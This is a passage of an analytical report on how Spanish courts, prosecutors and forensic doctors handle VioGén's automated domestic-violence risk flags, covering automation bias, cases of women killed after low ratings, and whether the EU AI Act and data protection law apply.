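The automated notice recommends further evaluation, but the duty judge, who handles the day's urgent cases, has other options too. She can order a forensic risk assessment, issue a protection order, add an electronic device that raises an alarm when the man comes near the woman, or send him to jail to await trial. She can also combine some of these, for instance by issuing a protection order based on the police report and asking for an expert opinion on whether to keep it.

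Under Spanish law, a judge can issue a protection order only if there are well-founded signs that the man has committed a crime and an objective risk to the victim. The flag is relevant only to the risk. If the judge in Zaragoza doubts that the man threatened anybody, the notice can't settle the question, because the officer's answers came mostly from the woman. If the case meets both conditions, the judge can ban the man from approaching her and decide who stays in the home and who looks after the children. The electronic device enforces the ban on approaching, so it is of little use without one.

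A prosecutor can request a forensic assessment and can ask for a protection order even if the woman does not. Prosecutors' responses to the notice may therefore matter as much as judges' responses.

### One doctor today or a team later

The judge must hold the hearing on a protection order within 72 hours of the request, so an expert opinion that takes longer comes too late for the first decision. Teresa Peramato Martín, the Spanish prosecution service's specialist on violence against women, raised this in the Fiscalía General del Estado's *Coordinación en aras a la mejor protección de las víctimas*, a letter of 10 January 2023 to specialist prosecutors around the country. She reminded them that judges should admit evidence if it is necessary, important and obtainable within 72 hours.

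A forensic assessment can meet that deadline, but only in its simpler form. In 2011 the Justice Ministry published a protocol for urgent assessments that aimed to give judges a report in less than 72 hours. In the current version, *Protocolo de valoración forense urgente del riesgo de violencia de género* (2020), the ministry's council on forensic medicine (Consejo Médico Forense) shortened the limit to the day of the request. That leaves little time for several experts to work together, so the forensic doctor on duty normally does the assessment alone.

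Ideally this doctor examines both the man and the woman and reads their medical records and the complete court file, which is a lot of work for one day. If the information is insufficient, the doctor has to explain why in the report and suggest how to fill the gaps. The doctor can also recommend a fuller assessment by a forensic unit, where a doctor, a psychologist and a social worker study the case by appointment.

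The "further evaluation" in the notice can therefore mean one doctor's opinion the same day or a team's opinion later. The team's opinion will be more thorough, but it will usually come too late to affect whether the judge grants the order, and it may not be ready when the police reassess the case after a week.

A 2004 law required the government and the regions to set up these units. *Plan de mejora para las Unidades de Valoración Forense Integral* (Grijalba Mazo and Barbería Marcalain, 2020) counts 24 in the territory where the Justice Ministry runs forensic services: the Balearic Islands, Castilla-La Mancha, Castilla y León, Extremadura, Murcia, Ceuta and Melilla. Between 2005 and 2013, the ministry added 28 psychologists, little more than one per unit, and 27 social workers to the forensic doctors already in post. In 2020 the units served 8.3 million people and 114 courts, only ten of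 which dealt exclusively with violence against women.

If judges followed the notice and sent every flagged case to a unit, each unit would have nearly 120 cases to assess. This rough estimate assumes that the area, which has about a fifth of Spain's population outside Catalonia and the Basque Country, has a proportional share of the 12,711 flagged cases open in May 2026, or about 2,800. At two working days per case, one round of assessments would take each team about a year of full-time work. Staffing has probably changed since 2020, but the units could assess every flagged case promptly only if it had grown a great deal.

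Distance is another problem. Each of the 24 units is meant to serve every judicial district in its area, but Peramato wrote in 2023 that some districts had no unit and that many cases needed a forensic assessment. A court in a small town may have no psychologist to call during a weekend shift, even though it is entitled to one's help. She suggested letting one specialised court serve several districts, so that experts would be available to all victims in the area, and asked prosecutors to report on the advantages and drawbacks. Some women would have to travel further, and she asked for measures to spare them the inconvenience.

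### Is the doctor's opinion independent?

A judge gains most from an expert who does more than repeat the police assessment. Experts are less certain to do so under the current protocol, because the Consejo Médico Forense recommends that doctors use the VFR, an adapted version of the police form with the same 35 risk factors and the H-scale. False alarms do more harm in court than in police work, and López-Ossorio and three co-authors acknowledge in the guide to the form that the tool is calibrated for police work.

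The protocol follows structured professional judgement, a method in which the expert works through a fixed list of factors so that nothing important is missed, but decides how much each factor matters in the case and may add others. The VFR result is one input, and the doctor may raise or lower the risk level, while police officers may only raise it. The doctor is therefore the first person after the police rating who can formally correct a false alarm before the judge decides.

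In the Zaragoza case, the doctor would open the file in VioGén and find a blank form. It is blank for data protection reasons, not to keep her from being influenced, and she can look up all the earlier ratings. The system supplies four of the 35 answers, including the man's police record and his breaches of earlier court orders, and she can't change them. For some of the other factors, a message appears if she answers "no" where the police answered "yes", but she can ignore it.

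Suppose the man denies ever threatening suicide and the doctor believes him. On the published scale, that one answer moves the case from the medium to the low band. An on-screen reminder that the police recorded suicide threats could prevent a terrible mistake if the man is lying, but it puts pressure on the doctor to repeat the officer's error if the officer misunderstood the woman.

The guide also advises doctors to read the police report and other documents before they examine anyone. This helps them ask better questions and challenge false statements, which matters because people involved in court cases often distort what they say. But the doctor may then learn the police rating, and that the case has a flag, before meeting the woman. The guide warns against letting a general impression of the case determine every answer, and against deciding too early that the victim is credible or the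 man is a good person. Doctors could reduce this risk by recording their own answers before looking up the earlier ratings.

The doctor has information that the police usually lack, especially medical records and an examination of the man. The forensic doctors' protocol also lists increasingly frequent physical violence and threats with weapons among the risk factors for homicide, whereas physical violence and weapons add nothing to the score on the published H-scale. A doctor who gives weight to those factors could have good reasons to disagree with the formula.

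The protocol also allows a more independent tool, the EPV-R, a Spanish scale for predicting serious violence against a partner that the Basque police use instead of VioGén. A different scale would still depend heavily on the same woman's account. But if the doctor and the police use the same form, a judge should be wary of treating two "high" ratings as two separate findings. The judge can learn more from what the doctor found out that the police did not know than from whether the levels match.

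Much of that detail stays in the forensic report. The head of the forensic unit in Valencia told Martínez Garay and her team that it does not go into VioGén. She doubted that women would want their sexual relationships and psychological problems recorded in a database that thousands of officials can open.

### How rarely courts asked for an assessment

The prosecution service's annual report for 2018, which the Consejo Médico Forense summarises in the protocol, said that assessments using the 2011 version were very rare. Prosecutors in Guadalajara reported none. Those in Ciudad Real reported their first, which concerned whether to lift a protection measure rather than grant one. Prosecutors in Seville and Valladolid said they lacked staff, and also lacked time because most cases went through fast-track trials. In general, prosecutors concluded that the police rating was the only risk assessment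 available when courts decided on protection.

The flag, introduced in March 2019, came with a recommendation for this kind of assessment. The Consejo thought the notices could lead to automatic requests for urgent assessments and more work for forensic institutes. The Consejo's president, Concepción López-Yuste Padial, warned in the foreword that the new protocol would be of little use if judges and prosecutors didn't request assessments.

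Almost four years after the first flags, Peramato still wrote of the "scant application" of the forensic protocol. This is the best evidence on the flag's effect in Spain, though it is indirect. If judges had routinely followed the recommendation, they would have ordered thousands of assessments, and nobody could have called the protocol little used. The letter gives no count, so the flag may still have raised the number from almost none to a few hundred. The letter also can't show how often judges order assessments now, under the 2025 rules.

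Peramato cited figures on protection orders from the governing body of the judiciary. In the third quarter of 2022, courts received 49,479 complaints and 10,302 requests for a protection order. They granted 6,873 orders, equal to two thirds of the requests but only 13.9 percent of the complaints. She thought this pointed to weak protection while cases were under way.

The figure is low mainly because nobody asked for an order in about four out of five complaints. Even if judges had granted every request, the share would have been only 21 percent. This explains why Peramato addressed prosecutors, who can request orders themselves. The right share is unknown, since some complaints don't involve enough danger or evidence for an order, and one woman may file several. The forensic protocol gives just over 168,000 complaints and more than 33,000 orders for the whole of 2019, or about 20 percent,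 although the two sets of figures may not count the same things.

About 12 percent of active VioGén cases have a flag, close to the 13.9 percent of complaints that led to an order. These figures don't show how many women are in both groups. They could be the same whether judges grant orders in most flagged cases or grant them no more often than in the rest.

### From a prompt to a standard request

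Peramato wrote the letter after a month in which men killed 12 partners or former partners, half of whom had already complained. She asked prosecutors on duty to check VioGén and the court registers and then request whatever they needed to determine the risk more precisely, in particular a forensic assessment. Up to this point, her instructions matched the recommendation in the automated notice.

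Her next instruction went much further. When the police rating is extreme, high or "medium of special relevance", prosecutors are to request the proximity device unless they think pretrial detention is appropriate. The instruction makes no exception for prosecutors who think a device is unnecessary, because the only alternative it mentions is more severe. The request also does not depend on what a forensic doctor finds. Prosecutors who follow the wording literally would therefore treat a flag meant to prompt them to seek more information as a reason to request a specific restriction.

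The flag makes this group more than ten times larger. In May 2026 the group included 12,770 active cases. It would have included 1,196 if the rule had covered only high and extreme risk. These figures do not measure how many requests prosecutors make in a year, because the courts had dealt with many of the cases months earlier.

Such a rule makes sense because a prosecutor on a busy shift can apply it immediately, whereas an assessment may never happen. It also addresses the lack of requests, the main weakness in the 2022 figures. A false alarm does less harm than it would with detention.

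A monitoring device also does some harm. The man has to wear it day and night, although he may pose no danger, and the woman has to live with its alarms. This can last a long time. The Fiscalía General del Estado asks prosecutors to request a device later if the risk increases, for example according to a new police rating, but doesn't ask them to request its removal if the risk falls. Where a device is appropriate, prosecutors should also include it in the final charges, so that it can monitor a ban on approaching the woman after a conviction.

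The rule also makes it harder for a judge to tell how many people have examined the risk. The police now have to ask for monitoring in flagged medium-risk cases too, so if the prosecutor follows the letter, the judge receives a police report and a prosecutor's request that both support a device. Both may be based on the same combination of answers on a police form, even though they look like two professional opinions.

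The judge still has to decide whether the device is justified in the individual case. She can ask the prosecutor what supports the request apart from the rating. A good answer would be that the man has been waiting outside the woman's workplace. If the prosecutor can only point to the flag, an urgent forensic assessment would be particularly useful.

### How much weight judges give the rating

Martínez Garay and her team interviewed judges, lawyers, police officers and forensic doctors and concluded that judges give VioGén's risk level only limited weight. As far as the team could find out by November 2022, courts did not generally use the level automatically to justify restrictions on suspects, but the team thought judges would probably rely on it more in future. This finding concerns the risk level, not the flag, and judges may underestimate how much a rating influences them.

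The team also searched legal databases for rulings that mentioned VioGén and found very few, so it asked the High Court of the Valencian Community for access to rulings by the region's specialised courts. A judge who doesn't mention the rating may have ignored it, or may have relied on it but based the written ruling on the threats and injuries, which are easier to defend on appeal.

This possibility is central to Sanz Gallardo's argument in *AI that suggests solutions* (2026). She describes the rating as an anchor, a first value that affects how people interpret everything they learn afterwards. A judge may then see an ambiguous message from the man as a threat after reading "high risk", but as an apology after reading "low risk". The judge wouldn't feel in either case that the computer had made the decision. Sanz Gallardo adds that a closed category makes a complicated situation look precise,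 and that judges can't check how the system arrived at it.

The mechanism is plausible, but she presents no data on judges' decisions. Her main figure, that officers keep the automatic level in 95 percent of assessments, is about the police. Officers fill in the form under time pressure and can't lower the result, whereas judges hear both sides and have to give reasons. She also cites a Politico report that only one in seven women who request police protection receive it, largely because of the risk level. In the 2022 figures, almost exactly one in seven complaints led to a court order. If Politico's figure comes from similar court statistics, it reflects requests and rulings, not police ratings.

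Rulings could show whether judges rely on the rating. *Anàlisi jurídica de les ordres de protecció a Catalunya* (Bodelón, Barcons and colleagues, 2019) examined 149 rulings on protection orders from 2014 to 2019 to find out why judges in Catalonia refused so many. According to its introduction, the five judicial districts with the highest refusal rates in Spain were all Catalan, and seven out of ten women there did not obtain an order, compared with a national refusal rate of 37 percent. The researchers answered 134 questions about each file and compared the outcome with the police risk rating, among other things.

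However, the study can't show what VioGén's flag does, because Catalonia has its own police tool, which Martínez Garay identifies as the RVD-BCN. The flag also didn't exist until March 2019, after most of the study period, and one court refused access to its 2019 files. The 149 rulings are not a random sample of Catalan cases, because court staff chose the files and a court in Girona did not take part.

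Bodelón and colleagues chose eight courts in seven districts, partly because their records differed. Between 2009 and 2018, the share of requests granted ranged from 25 percent in one district in Barcelona province to 93 percent in one in Lleida. Different cases may explain some of that gap, but it is so large that the judges' own habits probably matter too. Anyone who compares flagged cases in a generous court with unflagged cases in a strict one could easily mistake the judges' habits for an effect of the flag.

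### The data that would show the flag's effect

Neither the Valencia report nor the Catalan study isolates the effect of the flag on Spanish judges. To do that, researchers would have to link each VioGén record to its court file. For every case, they would need the H-score, the flag, the time the notice reached the court, any requests by the prosecutor, the dates when the judge ordered a forensic assessment and the result arrived, and the ruling. Even a count of flagged cases in which a forensic report was ready before the hearing would be much more informative than the phrase "scant application".

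The best comparison group is the 3,162 medium-risk cases that had no flag in May 2026. If the ministry gave researchers the H-score and the rule for the flag, the researchers could compare cases just above and just below the threshold. They would need to do this separately for each court, or at least account for each court's usual grant rate.

The ministry could also estimate the flag's effect by applying the current rule to cases from before March 2019 and finding those that would have been flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges ordered assessments in 4 percent of these cases before the change and in 10 percent of flagged cases afterwards, while the share in other medium-risk cases rose from 2 to 4 percent. Assessments in flagged cases would probably have risen by 2 points without the flag, so its estimated effect would be the remaining 4 points of the 6-point rise. This estimate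 would be less reliable because the police also began using a revised form in 2019, which changed which cases counted as medium-risk.

Later data have a different problem, because prosecutors have had instructions to request a device in flagged cases since January 2023. If judges have ordered more devices in those cases since then, the prosecutors' requests may be the cause, rather than the notice. Researchers could separate the two effects to some extent by comparing cases from before and after the letter, or by looking at forensic assessments, which the letter recommends whether or not a case carries the label.

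Showing that the flag prevents violence through the courts would be harder still, because the extra police protection may itself have a large effect. Martínez Garay describes a study by VioGén's developers in which new violence followed in 13.6 percent of cases with police protection and in 38.7 percent of 194 cases without it. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since the police had closed those 194 cases and then reopened them because of a new complaint.

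The ministry could run a randomized trial without withholding the warning from anybody by sending a notice in every flagged case and varying its form at random. Some judges would receive the present text, and others a short version on the first page with the three most important risk factors and the telephone number of the forensic doctor on duty. If the second group ordered more assessments in time for the hearing, the ministry could adopt the short version everywhere. The trial would show whether the short version makes judges more likely to ask for the evaluation, but it would not measure the effect of having a notice at all.

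## Killings after a low or medium risk rating in Spain

About seven in eight active VioGén cases have no flag, and most of those are low-risk. A judge who sees a reassuring risk rating may read the rest of the file less carefully, an omission error caused by automation bias. Two women died within weeks after a judge refused them a protection order, and both deaths led to disputes about the rating.

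### Lina in Málaga

In January 2025 Lina, a woman from Benalmádena, told police that her former partner had been threatening her at home. VioGén put her at medium risk. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, she asked a specialist court in Málaga for an order to keep him away from her and out of her home, and the judge refused. About three weeks later, on 9 February, her former partner allegedly let himself in with his key, and the house was soon on fire. Her children and mother escaped, but Lina died. Police arrested him.

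The BBC does not report why the judge refused the order or whether the case had a flag, and the court authorities did not let its reporters meet the judge. Medium-risk cases could already have a flag, and 79 percent of those active in May 2026 had one. If Lina's case had one, the judge refused the order despite a warning about lethal violence. If it didn't, the judge may have found the rating reassuring. The judge may also have seen too little evidence of a crime, in which case even an extreme rating would not have justified an order.

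The word "medium" may mislead because it sounds average, when fewer than one in six active cases in May 2026 were rated medium or higher. The rating also determined how soon police had to follow up. Officers had a week for a high-risk case and 30 days for a medium-risk one, and Lina died within those 30 days.

### A refusal that cited the lowest rating

In the early hours of 17 September 2016, Stefany González Escarramán, 26, took a medical report of her injuries to a post of the Guardia Civil, a national police force, in Sanlúcar la Mayor near Seville. She asked for a protection order against her husband. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), he had punched her in the face, choked her and thrown objects, one of which hit their three-year-old. VioGén rated the risk "not detected", then the lowest level. A judge refused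 the order the same day, and a month later her husband stabbed her to death in front of their two children.

*Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, by Estévez Mendoza, quotes the judge's grounds in this case. Each spouse accused the other of attacking and presented an injury report, the husband had no criminal record, and the officers had rated the risk "not detected". The judge concluded that there was no objective risk that justified an order. The New York Times mentions only the rating and the clean record, which makes the rating look more decisive than it does in the judge's text.

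The case was not flagged because VioGén had no flag until 2019. Today's system might not have flagged it either, since punching, choking and forced sex add no points on the published H-scale.

### Who was responsible

On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a high court with nationwide jurisdiction, ordered the Interior Ministry to pay the family €180,000. Each parent was to receive €20,000 and each child €70,000, according to The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020). The family had asked for about €376,000.

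The court did not rule on the judge's refusal because Spanish law has a separate procedure for judicial errors, which the family had not used. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) sets out the court's reasoning about the police. A police rating does not bind the judge, who alone decides whether the risk justifies an order, but it gives her specialised information she can use. The officers had formally followed the protocol, but the court held that they had failed to recognise an existing risk.

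The Council of State, the government's advisory body, had recommended rejecting the claim. Its majority did not think the police rating had caused the death and suggested that the family might claim for judicial error instead. The court preferred the opinion of four dissenters, who listed what the officers had missed or ignored. The medical report recorded a bruise under the woman's left eye and scratches on her neck. The dissenters found no recorded injuries on the husband, contrary to what the judge had written. His mother had seen the attack, but the officers had not looked for witnesses. They also had not checked his past in the Dominican Republic, where, according to his wife, he had wanted to kill his first wife with his police weapon.

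Some of the evidence came too late for the judge to consider. On 22 September the husband walked into a municipal office while staff were interviewing his wife, and they saw that she was terrified. The Guardia Civil was in touch with that office but left the rating unchanged. But the injury report and the woman's statement that her husband had forced her to have sex were both available on the day of the hearing.

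The court mainly criticized the officers' investigation, though Estévez Mendoza describes the ruling as compensation for a calculation error. The killing alone did not show that the rating was wrong, as the dissenters claimed it did. Because low risk is not zero risk, a few "not detected" cases would end in a killing even if every such rating were correct.

The rules at the time also meant that one mistaken police rating could leave a victim without a court order or police monitoring. The judge cited the rating as a reason to refuse the order. The rules set no date for reassessing a case with the lowest rating and no court order, and officers could mark it inactive, so the refusal allowed the police to stop following the case.

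It is difficult to prove that a higher rating would have saved a woman. Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, proposes compensating families for the lost chance of survival. Suppose that a higher rating would have had a 50 percent chance of persuading the judge to grant an order, and that the order would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing the killing. The lost chance would be 0.5 × 0.4, so the state would pay 20 percent of the damages. Under her proposal, it would pay nothing if the lost chance was below 10 percent and full damages if it was above 75 percent. She wants to base such estimates on VioGén's statistics, but nobody has measured how a different rating affects a judge's decision.

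### How judges describe their use of the rating

María del Carmen Gutiérrez, another gender violence judge in Málaga, told the BBC that the rating is "far from the only" element she uses to assess danger. Speaking generally and not about Lina, she said she sometimes grants an order when the rating is negligible or low, and sometimes finds no danger when it is medium or high. Her account suggests that she doesn't follow the rating mechanically, but she gave no numbers, so she may depart from it only rarely.

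At least one court granted a restraining order to a woman with a low rating. In January 2022, near Madrid, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated the risk low, so the case almost certainly had no flag, but she obtained a restraining order a few days later. Her husband largely ignored it, moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and killed her seven weeks after the beating. Her brother-in-law told The New York Times that he had asked her lawyer for help and heard that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". If that is accurate, the police still relied on the rating after a judge had decided she needed protection.

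Ángeles Carmona, then head of the judiciary's observatory on domestic and gender violence, called VioGén the best device available for protecting women's lives, according to AlgorithmWatch. A 2025 article in *Boletín Violencia de Género*, the bulletin of the judges' association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia, questions the system's transparency and the reliability of its ratings. Neither opinion shows how often judges follow VioGén's ratings.

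Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that officials defer to such systems out of automation bias and fear of blame. An official who overrules the result must justify the decision and takes the blame if it goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the protocol. This is plausible, but he bases it on documents and earlier research, not on new data about decisions. One of his examples is an attack that happens after an official lowers an abuser's alert level, but police officers can't lower VioGén's ratings. A rating also seems to protect judges from blame less than he suggests. After Lina's death, people attacked the judge on social media even though the police had rated the risk only medium.

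### The 95 percent figure

Critics who say Spanish police rely too much on VioGén often cite the figure that officers keep its automatic rating in 95 percent of cases. Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, cited it in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and concluded that officers were handing their decisions over to the system. Eticas did not measure the figure itself but credited it to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which is older than the current police form. The audit also states in one place that 95 percent of officers, rather than 95 percent of ratings, left the result unchanged. That is a very different claim, because if every officer changed one rating in 20, 95 percent of ratings would stand even though every officer had used their own judgement.

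The newest figure, which officials gave to The New York Times in 2024, is also about 95 percent. It may be a new count or the earlier figure repeated.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that officers rely too much on VioGén. Suppose officers assess 1,000 cases and raise the level in 50. If VioGén had rated only those 50 too low, the officers caught them all. If it had rated 200 too low, they missed at least 150. The agreement rate is 95 percent in both cases. Under the current rules, officers can't lower the level, so the rate also counts every case in which an officer thought it was too high. And since the rating is based on the officer's own answers, some agreement is expected.

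Comparing officers by workload would be a better test of over-reliance. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. If officers that busy changed fewer ratings than colleagues with more time and similar cases, over-reliance would be a likely explanation. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the system's. This might reduce over-reliance, and it would also record how often officers change their minds after seeing the rating.

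VioGén's developer López-Ossorio dismissed the Eticas audit because it did not use VioGén's data. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he asked the BBC. The criticism is fair, but the ministry controls the data and did not take up Eticas' 2018 offer of a free, confidential audit from the inside. López-Ossorio fears that an external audit could endanger the women in the system and compromise its procedures.

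### Why most of the women killed had a low rating

Martínez Garay and colleagues give the risk levels of 97 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a complaint. The deaths are from 2007 to 2016, 2019 and 2020, while the rates in the last column are for 2013 to 2015.

| Risk level | Women killed | Share of cases that ended in a killing |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 46 | 0.01% |
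| Low | 27 | 0.02% |
| Medium | 19 | 0.05% |
| High | 5 | 0.32% |
| Extreme | 0 | not given |

The killing rate rose with each risk level up to high, but three quarters of the women killed had one of the two lowest ratings because far more women have low ratings. In May 2026 there were 87,005 active cases at low risk, 14,736 at medium and 1,168 at high. At the rates in the table, about 17 killings would follow at low risk (87,005 × 0.0002), 7 at medium risk (14,736 × 0.0005) and 4 at high risk (1,168 × 0.0032). About three in five of the women killed would have had a low rating, even though a woman at high risk was 16 times as likely to be killed as a woman at low risk.

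The New York Times found that 55 of 98 women killed after a VioGén assessment had a negligible or low rating. The Interior Ministry also replied that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. A rating can hardly be blamed for those deaths. But the ministry declined to release the ratings of all 247 women killed since 2007 after an assessment.

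Gemma Galdon, the founder of Eticas, argues in The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) that without independent audits the ministry cannot confidently dismiss the killing of a woman rated low risk as an isolated case. She is right that the order of the risk levels does not show whether better questions or weights would have given some of these women a higher rating.

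The ratings may be less reliable for women born abroad, who are over-represented at the lower levels. The ministry attributes this to these women reporting new violence less often after a first complaint. Martínez Garay and colleagues suspect that some suffer new violence but don't go back to the police. Killings are a useful check because they come to light even if the woman never went back. From 2015 to 2021, men killed about 13 foreign-born women per million after a complaint, compared with about 2.5 per million women born in Spain. The gap does not prove that VioGén underrates foreign-born women, because they also suffer more violence and report it more. Comparing killing rates for the two groups at the same risk level would be a better test. Still, a judge has good reason to look more closely at a low rating if the woman might be afraid to return to the police.

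### What a single case can reveal about a judge

The Sanlúcar refusal shows that a judge can use a reassuring rating as a reason to deny protection, but not that the rating changed the outcome. The judge may have decided because of the conflicting accounts and added the rating as support. Even less is known about Lina's case, because neither the grounds for the decision nor the presence of a flag is public.

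A death is also a poor guide to which judges are careless. Two judges might each refuse orders to 1,000 women with low ratings, one after studying every file and the other after looking only at the rating. If 1 in 5,000 of the careful judge's refusals ended in a killing, and 2 in 5,000 of the careless judge's did, each would still probably go through all 1,000 cases without a killing. If only one of them did have a case that ended in a killing, and was named in the newspapers, it could easily be the careful judge.

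Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the courts. Researchers could start with an experiment on paper, sending several hundred judges the same file describing a black eye and an attempted strangling, with the risk rated "low" on half the copies and "high" on the rest. Judges may decide differently when no real woman is at risk, but if one group refused protection more often, the difference could come only from the rating. The researchers could then ask the judges who refused what violence the file described, to find out whether they had missed the strangling or had read about it and trusted the rating anyway.

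## What European law asks of the person who receives a flag

Suppose VioGén flags the woman's case in Zaragoza, and the duty judge finds the automated notice in the police report just before the hearing. Some European laws require the authorities to assess how much danger the woman is in, and others limit how far they may rely on a computer to do it. The best known of these laws, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (AI Act), may not apply to VioGén.

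### Is a weighted sum an "AI system"?

The AI Act regulates only "AI systems". Under Article 3, such a system must have some autonomy and must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. It may keep learning while in use but doesn't have to, so VioGén's fixed weights do not exclude it. The autonomy requirement is fairly easy to meet. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is autonomous enough if a person enters the information and the system then produces a result by itself. It is harder to decide whether VioGén "infers" in the sense the Act requires.

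VioGén looks like an AI system if one considers how its weights were set. The Commission counts inference that takes place while a system is being built, including supervised learning, in which the system learns from examples that people have labelled, such as emails marked as spam. The H-scale's developers calculated each factor's weight from the difference between cases labelled as killings and ordinary cases, which is arguably a very simple form of learning from labelled examples.

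VioGén looks much less like an AI system when judged by how it handles a new case. On the published H-scale, it adds together at most 13 numbers. The Act's preamble excludes systems that rely on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The guidelines also exclude "basic data processing" and systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule. They mention linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, and treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic processing; Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007.

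The argument for including VioGén seems stronger. The guidelines define basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, whereas VioGén's developers used data to set the weights. The remark about regression concerns systems that speed up or improve mathematical optimisation, for instance in weather simulations. The examples of simple prediction are also very crude, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

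Still, a government lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite. When the guidelines first appeared, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that they left the definition unclear. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) can settle the question.

### What the AI Act would require

If VioGén is an AI system, it is almost certainly "high-risk", the class with the strictest duties short of a ban. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Spain* (2025) notes that this class includes AI for law enforcement and the administration of justice. Annex III of the Act lists police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and systems that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling. VioGén does both. The Act exempts some systems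 that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people.

Annex III also covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It is unclear whether this includes the notice, since the police run VioGén and the judge only receives the result. The forensic doctors' version of the form is more likely to be covered, because the doctor fills it in for the court.

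Article 14 requires the provider, here the ministry, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act also names automation bias, and people must be able to remain aware of it, especially when a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, as the notice does.

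Article 26 requires the deployer, the body that uses the system, to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The police are clearly a deployer. Their officers may raise a rating but not lower it, so they can't override a false alarm, which is hard to reconcile with Article 14. The ministry could reply that the judge is free to disregard the notice. But if the judge provides the oversight, she needs to know how often the flag is wrong, and the notice would be the obvious place to tell her.

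Awareness is also a weak remedy. Training did not help the students in Skitka's simulator notice more of the events that the computer failed to announce. A written warning, such as the one Wisconsin attaches to a risk score, can at most remind a judge to question the flag she sees. If the warning comes only with a flag, a judge with an unflagged case never reads it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national supervision were not ready (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

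VioGén could remain outside the rules even longer. The AI Act generally does not apply to systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that this cut-off has moved to the new start date. VioGén-2 has been in use since 2025. However, the 2024 text set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. If the Omnibus left that deadline in place, the ministry must comply by then, or earlier if it significantly redesigns VioGén after the start date.

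Two other parts of the Act already apply to AI systems. One bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. VioGén is probably outside the ban because its assessment starts from a reported incident and includes the man's conduct. The other part concerns staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but under the Omnibus they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

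### When a person has to check the computer's result

Data protection law already applies to the notice, whether or not VioGén counts as AI. The main law for police and criminal courts is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016). Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law can authorise exceptions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Spain implemented the directive through Organic Law 7/2021, which requires a statute or EU law to authorise such exceptions expressly.

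If the judge in Zaragoza hears both sides and orders an electronic device because of the threats, her decision is not solely automated. Her decision would be harder to defend if she ordered a device in every flagged case without reading the file.

In 2006, the CJEU ruled against Spain for following flags too readily. Spanish authorities had refused entry or a visa to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared database. The alerts gave no reasons. The court held that Spain should first have checked whether the two posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, and that Germany had to make further information available. Biltgen, a CJEU judge, describes the case in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (2024).

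A 2022 CJEU judgment on screening air passengers went further by requiring a person to review every match individually and giving the reviewer's conclusion precedence over the computer's. In 2018 and 2019, five out of six people the automated screening identified had turned out to be false matches. The judgment also requires the screening criteria to take account of circumstances in a person's favour. If a case reaches court, the judge and, in principle, the person concerned must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them.

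These judgments concern free movement and passenger data, so they do not directly bind a Spanish judge who receives a VioGén notice. But the same reasoning would expose several weaknesses in VioGén. Far more than five in six flagged cases never end in a killing. VioGén includes factors in the man's favour, such as remorse, only when the police reassess the case. Neither the judge nor the defence can examine the current formula. The CJEU ruled out self-learning software for passenger screening partly because people might be unable to find out why it had flagged them. VioGén doesn't learn by itself, but because its formula is secret, the man's lawyer faces much the same problem.

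Article 7 of Directive 2016/680 may be the most useful rule for the judge. Authorities must, as far as possible, distinguish facts from personal assessments. When they pass on personal data, they must also, as far as possible, add what the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and up to date the data are. A conviction for assault is a fact, whereas "exaggerated jealousy" is partly an officer's opinion. The judge therefore has good grounds to ask which answers came from documents and which came only from the woman's account.

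Article 7 also casts doubt on telling courts about a reassessment only when the risk has risen. If the police rated a risk medium on 1 October and lowered it to low in November, a judge who reviews a device in December needs to know about the change, even if the October rating was right at the time.

### Can the score itself be the decision?

A ruling about a German credit agency, SCHUFA, makes it harder to argue that a computer only advises and a human decides. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it gave her only a general outline, called the details a trade secret, and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The CJEU (2023) held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

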